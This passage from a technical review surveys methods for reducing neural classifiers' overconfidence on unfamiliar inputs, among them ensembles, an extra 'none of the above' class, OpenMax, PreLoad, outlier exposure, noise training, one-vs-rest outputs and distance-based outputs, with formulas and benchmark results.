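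On CIFAR-100, a much larger network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, reached 74.72% accuracy with COOL and 72.79% without it. COOL without dropout reached 73.5%, still higher than the ordinary network with dropout. Kardan and Stanley suggest that training many competing members lets larger networks avoid overfitting. These results make COOL easier to adopt, but they don't measure how it handles unfamiliar images, because every test image belonged to a known class.

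### Fitted ensembles

In their 2021 paper, Kardan and colleagues kept the merging test but replaced COOL with fitted ensembles, in which networks trained on groups of classes can lower an ordinary classifier's probabilities. For ten-class datasets, they used four grouped networks. Two of the networks paired neighbouring classes, such as 0 with 1 or 1 with 2, and the other two paired alternate classes.

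Kardan and colleagues first compared five fitted ensembles, containing 25 networks in total, with an ordinary ensemble of 50. After training on MNIST digits, the ordinary ensemble had a confidence above 95% on about 34% of images from notMNIST, a set of letters in a similar format. The fitted ensembles reduced this to 15.5%. However, taking the lowest of several probabilities reduces confidence on familiar images too, and the paper does not report how many genuine digits stayed above 95%. Spigler's thresholded accuracy was meant to capture this.

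The merging test split each dataset's classes into two halves. Fitted ensembles raised the merged accuracy from 98.27% to 98.70% on MNIST, from 93.11% to 94.01% on the house numbers of SVHN, from 82.39% to 83.45% on CIFAR-10, and from 60.80% to 62.80% on CIFAR-100. These gains are small but, unlike COOL's, they extend to test photographs. The fitted version also required more computing because it used 12 networks for each half of the classes, while the ordinary version used three, so part of the gain may come from the extra networks.

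Kardan and colleagues also tested a fitted ensemble on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They trained one ordinary network and two that sorted images into 500 pairs of classes, then compared this ensemble with two ordinary ensembles of two networks each. One ordinary ensemble used the same architecture for both networks, and the other combined two deeper, ready-made networks with different architectures. The table gives the AUROC for separating ImageNet photographs from four kinds of unfamiliar image.

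| Unfamiliar images | Fitted ensemble | Same architecture | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued noise | 0.945 | 0.899 | 0.874 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.949 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Textures | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.765 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.973 |

The fitted ensemble beat the same-architecture ensemble on all four. It lowered average confidence much more on mislabelled photographs (from 0.53 to 0.30) than on correctly labelled ones (from 0.86 to 0.75).

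The house numbers show how much such results depend on the choice of networks and test images. The same-architecture ensemble did worse than chance, so it was usually more confident about a house number than about an ImageNet photograph. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, the ensemble with different architectures let through 16% of the house numbers, while the fitted ensemble let through 84%. The networks in the different-architecture ensemble were also deeper and more accurate, so the difference in architecture may not be the only reason for the gap. Kardan and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of diversity.

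None of these comparisons included COOL, so it is unknown whether a few extra output units could achieve some of the same benefit with fewer computing resources.

### Later use of COOL

In *Fool the COOL*, Wagner, Panati and Brüggenwirth (2021) proposed COOL for networks that recognise targets in synthetic aperture radar images, which a moving radar builds up from many echoes. Such networks typically use softmax and have no way to reject an image. The researchers compared several ways to make them more robust, including training on noisy samples, and noted that COOL's confidence varies more than softmax's. They tested robustness with DeepFool, an algorithm that changes real images slightly until the network mislabels them. Because these are adversarial examples, the results are only indirect evidence about overgeneralization.

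Surveys still mention COOL. *Open World Object Detection* (2024), for example, lists it among classifiers for open-set recognition. But there appears to be no published test of COOL on a current benchmark for unfamiliar images. One such benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), reports results for nearly 40 methods and their combinations on ImageNet.

Testing COOL on that scale would take more work than testing many other methods, because OpenOOD can evaluate existing ImageNet networks but COOL needs a network trained with its own output layer. With ten members for each of 1,000 classes, that layer would have 10,000 units. On a network with 2,048 features, it would need about 20 million weights instead of 2 million.

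## Does adding a "none of the above" class solve the problem?

An extra class helps a great deal against unfamiliar inputs that resemble its training examples, and much less against others. The network is trained to put a collection of unfamiliar inputs, known as outliers, in a class of their own. This is a more obvious remedy than COOL, which uses no unfamiliar inputs in training. A digit classifier, for example, gets an eleventh output for "none of the known classes". One softmax covers all eleven outputs, so the digits get little probability when the extra class gets most of it.

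### What the extra class learns

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what such a network would output if it had unlimited data and could fit any function. Let p_in(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x, p_out(x) the density of outliers, and λ the number of outliers per familiar example in training. Then

P(extra | x) = λ p_out(x) / (p_in(x) + λ p_out(x))

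Adding a "none of the above" class multiplies each known class's ordinary probability by 1 − P(extra | x). Suppose outliers and familiar examples are equally common in training, and outliers are four times as dense as familiar examples around a given input. The extra class then gets a probability of 0.8. If an ordinary classifier would call the input a cat with a probability of 0.99, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.198.

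The extra class thus lets a network estimate how common an input is in the familiar data relative to the outliers, which an ordinary classifier does not do. If the outliers are uniform noise, their density p_out is the same everywhere, so the extra class ranks inputs exactly as the density of the familiar data would. Bitterwolf and colleagues see this as a reason not to rely on noise, because a network can learn to tell photographs from noise without learning anything about photographs of other classes.

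At an input where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0. No training example lies there, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Unknowns that the outliers miss

Bendale and Boult argue that nobody can train on every possible unknown object. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how much this matters by training CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers with an extra class, using varied photographs from the Open Images collection as outliers. They scored each input in two ways, by the probability of the extra class and by the highest probability of any known class. The table gives the FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

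| Network and score | New Open Images photographs | House numbers (SVHN) | The other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Ordinary network, confidence | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Extra class, its own probability | 0.05% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Extra class, highest known probability | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% |
| **Trained on CIFAR-100** | | | |
| Ordinary network, confidence | 80.8% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
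| Extra class, its own probability | 0.07% | 11.6% | 93.9% |
| Extra class, highest known probability | 1.3% | 37.1% | 84.5% |

The extra class rejected nearly all new photographs from Open Images, the collection that supplied its training outliers. Its probability was worse than an ordinary network's confidence at detecting images from the other CIFAR dataset. A likely reason is that the two CIFAR datasets resemble each other more than either resembles Open Images, so images from both receive a low "none of the above" probability.

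The highest probability among the known classes did better on these near-OOD images because it also falls when the network splits probability between known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest choice when nothing is known about the unfamiliar inputs the network will receive.

An extra class can work almost perfectly when the known classes are narrow. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases, using 1,600 varied photographs as outliers for the extra class. This class separated leaves from cars, textures and flowers with an AUROC of at least 0.999, though none of the outliers came from those three datasets. The ordinary network scored 0.482 on cars, slightly worse than chance.

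Every known class in this task shows an apple leaf, so the network can succeed by learning to recognize apple leaves, and almost any photograph of something else helps it learn that. A leaf with an unfamiliar disease would be a harder test. Shah could have used the original dataset's rarer labels for this, but kept only the five most common labels.

### When outliers outnumber familiar examples

Outliers are easy to collect in bulk. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. If every image counts equally in the loss, λ is 6, and an input with equal probability density in both sets gets an extra-class probability of 6/7, or 0.86. Giving each outlier one sixth of the weight lowers this to 0.5.

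In the ideal formula, changing λ changes the extra class's probability but not the order in which that probability ranks inputs, so its AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. But the predicted labels can change. With a large λ, the network may label an unusual cat "none of the above".

Bitterwolf and colleagues weighted the two sources equally, and their extra-class networks reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.6% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the ordinary networks. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, adding the class lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on the details of training.

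### Losing to a known class far away

In a ReLU network, the logit of the extra class is one more linear function of the features. The theorem on high confidence far from the data therefore still applies with K + 1 classes, and the network may assign that high confidence to a known class.

Suppose that along some ray, one known class has the logit 2t, another has 0, and the extra class has t + 5. At t = 2, where there might be outliers, the extra class gets a probability of 0.95. Beyond t = 5 the first known class leads, and at t = 10 its probability is 0.993, so the network accepts an input much stranger than the one it rejected at t = 2.

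Rashid and colleagues tested this by multiplying images of uniform noise by 10,000. Averaged over five training runs on CIFAR-10, the plain extra class had an FPR95 of 20%, with an error bar of 20 points. One network accepting every scaled-up image and the other four accepting none would produce these figures. This all-or-nothing pattern makes sense because noise images have only positive pixel values and so point in broadly similar directions.

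The direction in which the noise is moved also matters. On MNIST, the network with the extra class rejected all the enlarged noise, but it accepted 99.9% of the noise images that the researchers moved a distance of 10,000 in random directions.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's design, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to an already trained network and uses no outliers in training. It uses all the logits that the network produces for an image, not just the highest. Bendale and Boult reasoned that the other logits are informative because an image of a real hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish, while an image that fools the network into labeling it a hammerhead may not.

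The preparation takes three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, average the lists of logits. This average is the class mean.
3. Measure how far each image lies from its class mean, and fit a Weibull curve, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main experiment). The fitted curve F(d) is near 0 at ordinary distances and near 1 at distances that few training images reach.

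OpenMax then scores a new image as follows:

1. Take the α classes with the highest logits and measure the image's distance d from each class mean.
2. For the class in rank i, compute the fraction r = ((α − i)/α) × F(d).
3. Move that fraction of the class's logit to the "unknown" class.
4. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits.
5. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

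The formula printed in the paper has 1 − F(d) instead of F(d). This appears to be a mistake, because it would penalise images close to the class mean, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

If three classes have logits of 10, 4 and 1, ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.997. If the image is far from every class mean, with F(d) = 0.9 for each, OpenMax with α = 3 subtracts 6 from the first logit and 1.2 from the second. The logits become 4, 2.8 and 1, and "unknown" gets the 7.2 that was subtracted, which gives it a probability of 0.95. If the image is instead close to the first class mean, with F(d) = 0.05 for that class, the first class keeps a probability above 0.99.

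Using a pretrained AlexNet, Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, 15,000 photographs from 360 categories the network had not been trained on, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than softmax without a threshold.

Bendale and Boult's examples suggest that OpenMax works better on fooling images than on real unfamiliar objects. It reduced the probability of "baseball" from 1.0 to 0.00 for a fooling image given that label, but increased it from 0.15 to 0.17 for a similarly labelled photograph of rocks. They acknowledge that an unknown object closely related to a known class, such as another type of shark, may lie too near the class mean for OpenMax to reject it, so they kept the probability threshold.

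The fooling images came from earlier searches against ordinary networks. Bendale and Boult argue that fooling OpenMax would be harder, because an image would also need suitable values for the other 999 logits, but they did not search for such images. OpenMax still needs some unfamiliar images, because Bendale and Boult used a sample of them to choose the threshold, the number of distances in the Weibull fit, and α.

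"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proves that OpenMax accepts inputs only within a limited region. But that region is defined by distances between logit vectors, so the proof gives no protection against feature collapse.

### PreLoad

Rashid and colleagues changed the extra logit itself so that it must win far from the data. Their design, PreLoad (short for "Producing Larger Logits away from Data"), keeps linear logits for the known classes and gives the extra class

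z_extra = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + … + w_d h_d² + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the features, and each weight is the exponential of a learned number, so it is always positive. As with a plain extra class, training uses the known classes' labels for familiar images and the label "extra" for outliers.

The proof compares rates of growth. Let ‖h‖ be the length of the feature vector, w_c the weight vector of a known class c, and m the smallest weight in the extra logit. Then

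z_c ≤ ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ + b_c,  z_extra ≥ m‖h‖² + b

The square eventually overtakes the linear term if ‖h‖ grows without limit. If ‖h‖ stays bounded, the lead of every known class is also bounded, so no known class's probability can approach 1. This argument holds for any type of hidden layer.

For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove the stronger result that the extra class ends up with the highest probability along almost every ray. They assume that no two features have the same slope, which is false whenever two ReLU units are both off, since both slopes are then zero. But it is enough for one feature to keep growing. If none does, the logits of the known classes also level off, and the confidence stays where it was.

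The extra class may not have the highest logit until an input's features are large. Suppose there is one feature, t, the known classes have logits of 2t and 0, and the extra class has a logit of 0.1t² − 5. As t increases from 0, the extra class has the highest logit only once t exceeds about 22.2.

| t | First known class's logit | Extra logit | First known class's probability | Extra class's probability |
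|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −4.6 | 0.982 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000003 |
| 20 | 40 | 35 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 22 | 44 | 43.4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 50 | 57.5 | 0.0006 | 0.9994 |

The extra class wins only beyond t ≈ 22. If the familiar data lie around t = 2, an input five times as far out gets higher confidence than the familiar data, just as in an ordinary network. The guarantee covers only very distant inputs, and the results for nearer ones depend on what the network learns from the outliers. Training might, for example, raise the constant from −5 to 5. The first known class would then win only between t ≈ 2.9 and t ≈ 17.1.

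The benchmark results are consistent with this explanation. The table shows FPR95 averaged over five runs. The columns for images within the valid pixel range also average over six test sets, two of which are noise. The far-noise columns use the noise images multiplied by 10,000.

| Training set | Ordinary, valid range | Extra class, valid range | PreLoad, valid range | Extra class, far noise | PreLoad, far noise |
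|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 53.5% | 0% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 80.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 0% |

PreLoad rejected all the far noise, as the theorem predicts. In the valid range, it did about as well as the plain extra class, so the squared features added little there. They may even have made results worse on MNIST, where PreLoad accepted 29.7% of handwritten letters, compared with 17.0% for the plain extra class and 32.1% for the ordinary network.

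PreLoad gave mixed results on near-OOD photographs. The CIFAR-10 network with PreLoad accepted 27.3% of CIFAR-100 photographs, down from 58.8% for the ordinary network. The CIFAR-100 network with PreLoad accepted 80.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 79.2% for the ordinary one.

PreLoad also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 71.9%. A version that adds the extra class to an already trained network and trains it for a few more passes kept accuracy at 76.8%, but its average FPR95 was 39.5%, compared with 25.9% for the original.

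### Training the ordinary outputs to be flat

Outliers can also be useful without an extra class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained networks to spread the probability evenly over the known classes whenever the input is an outlier. Outlier exposure, as they call it, adds this loss for each outlier to the usual loss on familiar examples:

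−(1/K) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K)

A classifier can instead be trained to give every known class equal probability on outliers, using the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and its output as the loss. With ten classes, this loss is 2.30 when every class has a probability of 0.1, and 6.12 when one class has 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this training significantly improved anomaly detection on language and image tasks, including for kinds of anomaly absent from the training outliers.

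Outlier exposure and an extra class estimate much the same thing. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the ideal confidence after outlier exposure is

confidence = q × c + (1 − q)/K

where q is the probability that the input is familiar and c is the confidence of an ordinary classifier. For the input with q = 0.2 and c = 0.99, the confidence with ten classes is 0.28.

Under this formula, confidence cannot always indicate whether an input is familiar. If a photograph fits both classes of a cat and dog classifier equally, then c = 0.5 and the confidence is 0.5 whatever the value of q. An extra class would still indicate whether the photograph is familiar, because its probability depends only on q.

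Outlier exposure can be hard to train. Shah found that it did not train stably from scratch on about 10,000 leaf photographs, so the experiments started from an already trained classifier. When the learning rate was too high and the outliers were weighted too heavily, the network spread its probabilities roughly evenly across the classes for familiar leaves as well.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a similar remedy that uses artificial noise instead of collected images. Half of their noise images are training images with shuffled pixels, and half are uniform noise. They blur both kinds and stretch the contrast back to the full range. In the simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), noise images make up half of every training batch, and the loss on each one is the logarithm of the network's confidence.

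ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) adds a search for the most confidently labelled image that can be made from each noise image by changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and then trains the network to give that image low confidence. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 0.1 is the lowest possible value. "Adversarial noise" comes from a similar but longer search at test time.

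| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA removed all confidence on ordinary noise but almost none on adversarial noise, which is ordinary noise with a limited change to each pixel. A network trained to have low confidence on outliers can therefore still be confident on inputs close to them. ACET removed the confidence on adversarial noise as well. Neither method helped with CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 0.856 for the ordinary network, 0.850 with CEDA and 0.852 with ACET.

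The architecture stays the same, so the ReLU theorem still applies. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test, which enlarges noise images until the confidence reaches 99.9%, on networks trained with ACET. The last column gives the share of enlarged images that still got more than 95% confidence after being brought back into the valid range. For ordinary networks, that share was at least 98.7%.

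| Training set | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% once back in range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-100, ACET left the factor unchanged but removed all the confident predictions within the valid range. Training lowered the network's confidence where there was training noise, and beyond that range the network extrapolated as before.

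### Outliers made by optimal transport

Noise looks nothing like a photograph, which may be why it teaches the network so little about unfamiliar photographs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a way to make outliers that resemble the training data more closely:

1. Train an autoencoder that turns each training image into a code of 256 numbers and back into an image.
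2. Match a uniform cloud of points to the codes so that every code receives an equal share of the cloud and the total squared distance is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem, and its solution divides the space into convex cells, one for each code.
3. For each pair of neighbouring cells, measure the angle between their codes. Keep the 10% of borders with the largest angles.
4. Blend the two codes on either side of such a border and turn the result back into an image.

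The outliers are blends of two dissimilar training images and make up half of each training batch. The network learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes for them. Blending images or codes without choosing borders this way reduced confidence on unfamiliar images much less.

The researchers compared their method with earlier ones on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Only outlier exposure used outside photographs.

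| Measure | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET | Outlier exposure | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 5.79% | 8.55% | 6.87% | 6.80% | 7.52% |
| Mean confidence, noise | 0.856 | 0.605 | 0.647 | 0.101 | 0.162 |
| Mean confidence, adversarial noise | 0.989 | 0.430 | 0.100 | 0.912 | 0.264 |
| Mean confidence, house numbers | 0.842 | 0.716 | 0.822 | 0.558 | 0.132 |
| Mean confidence, CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.648 |
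| AUROC, house numbers | 0.913 | 0.926 | 0.890 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.862 | 0.872 |

The new method almost eliminated overconfidence on house numbers. On the unfamiliar photographs in CIFAR-100, it reduced mean confidence by about 0.21, but the AUROC fell slightly, so the network got no better at distinguishing them from familiar ones. None of the four methods raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 above that of the ordinary network.

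Test error also rose with all four methods. For optimal transport, one reason could be that it ignores the labels when choosing borders. It might blend two dissimilar photographs of cats, and the network would then learn to give low-confidence predictions for an image that still looks like a cat.

On ImageNet, the method's gains were small. FPR95 fell from 66.8% to 64.0% on a set of Open Images photographs and from 52.8% to 49.2% on photographs of plants and animals, while test error rose from 23.9% to 26.4%.

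The comparison also casts doubt on Hein and colleagues' finding that ACET lowered mean confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. Here, ACET lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.82. Lower confidence on noise evidently carries over to real images in some training runs but not in others.

### Separating the output layer from the outlier data

Most of the gain on valid images comes from training on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the competing designs on the same networks with the same schedule and outliers, then averaged the FPR95 over five combinations of training set and outlier set. The average was 60.8% for ordinary networks, 19.5% for outlier exposure, and 19.3% for networks with an extra class when scored by that class's probability. Scoring the networks with an extra class by their highest known-class probability instead gave 19.6%.

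Rashid and colleagues also used the same outliers for both methods and found a larger difference. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 (lower is better) was 60.2% for outlier exposure and 27.5% for the plain extra class. On CIFAR-10, it was 11.7% and 5.7%, respectively.

The choice of score may explain part of this. A CIFAR-100 network is often unsure which of 100 classes a familiar photograph belongs to, so a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs must be low, and many unfamiliar images pass it. Using the extra class's probability as the score avoids this problem. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, that score let through 11.6% of house-number images, while the highest known-class probability let through 37.1%. The highest known-class probability did better on near-OOD photographs, so the better score depends on which unfamiliar inputs are likely.

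The extra class seems to have an even larger advantage in Shah's leaf classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.999 on flowers compared with 0.826 for outlier exposure. Shah used the same 1,600 outliers to train both networks, but started the extra-class network from general ImageNet weights and gave it a separate yes-or-no output for each class. For outlier exposure, Shah only fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier, at a much lower learning rate. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

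Training on outliers can also improve the hidden layers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network with an ordinary softmax for the known classes and a separate output that distinguished familiar images from outliers. The two shared only the hidden layers, and the softmax loss did not include outliers. Thresholding the softmax confidence alone still gave an average FPR95 of 29.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.0% for a network trained without outliers. On CIFAR-100, the average barely changed, from 67.6% without outliers to 67.2% with them.

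## Can outputs based on distance, or one yes-or-no per class, stay quiet on unfamiliar inputs?

Unlike a plain extra class, two other changes to the output layer don't require outliers in training. One-vs-rest outputs give each class its own yes-or-no probability, so all of them can be low at once. Distance-based outputs score each class by how close the feature vector is to a learned centre. Together, they keep every output low when a feature vector is far from all the centres. Whether an unfamiliar image produces such a feature vector depends on the hidden layers.

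### One sigmoid per class

A one-vs-rest output layer passes each class's logit through its own sigmoid function:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

With a separate sigmoid for each class, logits of −4, −5 and −6 give probabilities of 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002, which together mean "none of these". Softmax would give the first class 0.67. The training loss on each example is −log p for the correct class plus −log(1 − p) for every other class, so examples of the other classes train each output to be low.

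With only two classes, giving each class its own yes-or-no output changes nothing. Every apple is a yes for the apple output and a no for the watermelon output, so the best-fitting watermelon output is one minus the best-fitting apple output. The network still labels a 50 kg fruit a watermelon with near certainty.

With three or more classes, the outputs can all be low in the space between the classes. Suppose there are two features, and the training examples of classes A, B and C cluster around three points, each 4 units from the origin, in directions 120° apart. Let each class's logit be twice the input's distance from the origin along that class's direction, minus 4.

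| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of cluster A | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Origin, between the clusters | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 100 units out, in A's direction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 units out, directly away from A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The layer rejects the origin but accepts every input far enough from it. A sigmoid on a linear score is above 0.5 everywhere on one side of a straight border in feature space, and it approaches 1 as the input moves farther into that side. In this layout, an input that moves far enough from the origin in any direction ends up on the accepting side of at least one class's border.

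ReLU hidden layers do not ensure that per-class sigmoid outputs stay low on unfamiliar inputs. A sigmoid is a softmax over two classes, one of which has a fixed logit of 0, so the theorem on high confidence far from the data applies to each output separately. Along almost every ray, each output tends to 0 or 1. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) replaces each linear score with a small ReLU network, which can bend the border around a class. Far from the data, that network is linear again, and the training data does not ensure that its sigmoid output tends to 0.

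### DOC and its thresholds

*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) uses one-vs-rest outputs to sort documents by topic and reject those on new topics. It rejects a document if every output falls below its class's threshold, and otherwise picks the class with the highest output.

Shu and colleagues set each class's threshold using that class's training documents. They collect the probabilities that the network gives the class on those documents. They treat these as the lower half of a bell curve centred on 1, add a mirror image above 1, and compute the standard deviation σ. The threshold is 1 − 3σ, or 0.5 if that is higher. For example, if σ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.7.

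They tested the method on 20 newsgroups and on Amazon reviews of 50 product types, training on some of the classes and testing on all of them. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its documents that the classifier finds with the share of documents assigned to the class that belong there. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the known classes and the class of rejected documents.

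| Data and share of classes in training | OpenMax | One-vs-rest, threshold 0.5 | DOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, 25% | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| Newsgroups, 50% | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| Newsgroups, 75% | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Reviews, 25% | 41.6 | 51.1 | 61.2 |
| Reviews, 50% | 57.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Reviews, 75% | 64.2 | 66.2 | 66.6 |

DOC outperforms OpenMax by a wide margin when most topics are new. However, Shu and colleagues ran OpenMax with its default settings and didn't test the simplest alternative, an ordinary softmax with a threshold. OpenMax's inventors had tuned it on a sample of unfamiliar images, so the default settings may have put it at a disadvantage. Without the softmax comparison, we can't tell how much of DOC's gain comes from its sigmoids.

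The fitted thresholds also don't stop DOC from accepting documents far beyond the known topics. Raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the border from a logit of 0 to 0.85, so DOC rejects more documents that fall between the known topics, but the accepted region is still everything on one side of the border, however far away.

### Requiring a no from every other class

In the three-class example, the point directly away from A gets a probability of 1 for both B and C. If every input belongs to exactly one class, that is a contradiction, and a classifier can treat it as a warning. Wójcik, Grela and colleagues (2022), in *SLOVA*, multiply each class's probability by the probabilities that the input belongs to none of the others:

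score of class k = p_k × product of (1 − p_j) over all other classes j

Outputs of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.01 give the first class a score of only 0.02. Like COOL, the method lowers every score when the outputs conflict, but it needs no extra output units and works on a one-vs-rest classifier that has already been trained.

Wójcik and colleagues also give a theorem that, far from the data, each output of a ReLU network tends to 0 or 1, and the score tends to 1 only if exactly one output tends to 1. They treat the outputs as independent coin flips and put the chance of this at 1/2ᴷ for K classes, or 0.1% for ten. But that is the chance that one particular class has the only high output. It could be any of the K classes, so the chance is K/2ᴷ, or about 1% for ten.

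Treating the outputs as coin flips is also a strong assumption, because the directions of the weights determine which outputs tend to 1. With three classes, the corrected formula gives a 37.5% chance that exactly one output tends to 1. In the three-class layout above, this happens in half of all directions, including the direction of each class. The method therefore reduces overgeneralization far from the data but doesn't rule it out.

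On images, the method lowered confidence on every unfamiliar dataset tested. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 with softmax to 0.644 with the method. It fell from 0.764 to 0.640 on CIFAR-100, where training on noise had no effect, and from 0.738 to 0.566 on classrooms. Mean confidence on ImageNet photographs fell from 0.864 to 0.180, but these images were 224 pixels wide while the others were 32, so size may explain part of the difference.

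We cannot tell from these averages whether the method separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, because a product of ten factors lowers confidence on familiar images too. Wójcik and colleagues report test error and mean confidence for this experiment, but no AUROC. They correct for the drop in confidence with a final calibration step, fitted partly on noise images labeled "none", so the complete method does use some artificial outliers.

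### Closeness to a centre

A linear score keeps rising as an input moves away from the border. A radial basis function instead depends only on the distance from a centre c. The usual choice is exp(−γ‖x − c‖²), a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. A larger γ makes the bell narrower.

Hein and colleagues analysed a network that places one bell on each training point, uses weighted sums of the bells as logits, and applies softmax. Suppose an input is at least a distance r from every training point. Each bell is then at most exp(−γr²), so two classes' logits differ by at most α exp(−γr²), where α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Nearly equal logits give nearly equal probabilities, and every class's probability is within ε of 1/K once

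r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(α / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and α = 100, all probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 at distances of 2.64 or more, and between 0.099 and 0.101 at distances of 3.04 or more.

This network's confidence tends to 1/K in every direction, and the formula gives the distance needed to get close to that value, whereas a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction and the theorem gives no distance. The result also covers holes in the training data, because only the distance to the nearest training point matters. In the two-circle problem with an inner radius of 0.5, α = 100 and ε = 0.01, both classes get a probability close to 0.5 at the centre of the hole if γ is at least 34, which means bells with a standard deviation of at most about 0.12. Narrower bells also prevent confident labels in smaller holes, but they reject more genuine class members that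 fall between training points.

The theorem uses distance between raw inputs, which works poorly for photographs because two pictures of the same cat can differ at nearly every pixel. Hein and colleagues call obtaining a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

Placing the bell-shaped units after the hidden layers gives a weaker guarantee. If at least one feature of a ReLU network keeps growing as the input moves along a ray, the feature vector moves away from every centre, so every unit's output tends to 0. However, we don't know in advance how far the input must move before the outputs become small, and the guarantee doesn't cover an unfamiliar image whose feature vector lies near a centre.

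### Softmax can cancel the distance

Replacing linear logits with distances is not enough if softmax follows. Take the negative squared distance from the feature vector h to the centre c_k as the logit of class k:

−‖h − c_k‖² = −‖h‖² + 2c_k · h − ‖c_k‖²

Only the term −‖h‖² makes the logit fall in every direction. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, which depends only on differences between logits. This leaves an ordinary linear logit with weights 2c_k and bias −‖c_k‖², so the classifier overgeneralizes as before.

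Using plain distances instead of squared ones prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, because, by the triangle inequality, an input's distances to two centres cannot differ by more than the distance between the centres. But if two centres are 10 units apart, a two-class network can still reach 99.995% confidence. It does so at either centre and at every point beyond it on the line through both, even a million units away. If an input moves away at 60° to that line, confidence levels off at 99.3%.

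A constant can restore the information that softmax discards. LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading characters, had distance-based outputs, as Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) recount in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*. Its feature vector had to match a target pattern for each character, taken from a small black-and-white picture of that character. One of its two training losses was

d_y + log(exp(−λ) + exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−d_K))

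where d_k is the squared distance to class k's pattern, y is the correct class and λ is a constant. Habib Zadeh and colleagues point out that this is the loss of a softmax with one additional class, "none", whose logit is always −λ. That class wins whenever the smallest distance exceeds λ. With λ = 10, distances of 2 and 30 give "none" a probability of 0.0003, while distances of 50 and 60 give it a probability of almost 1.

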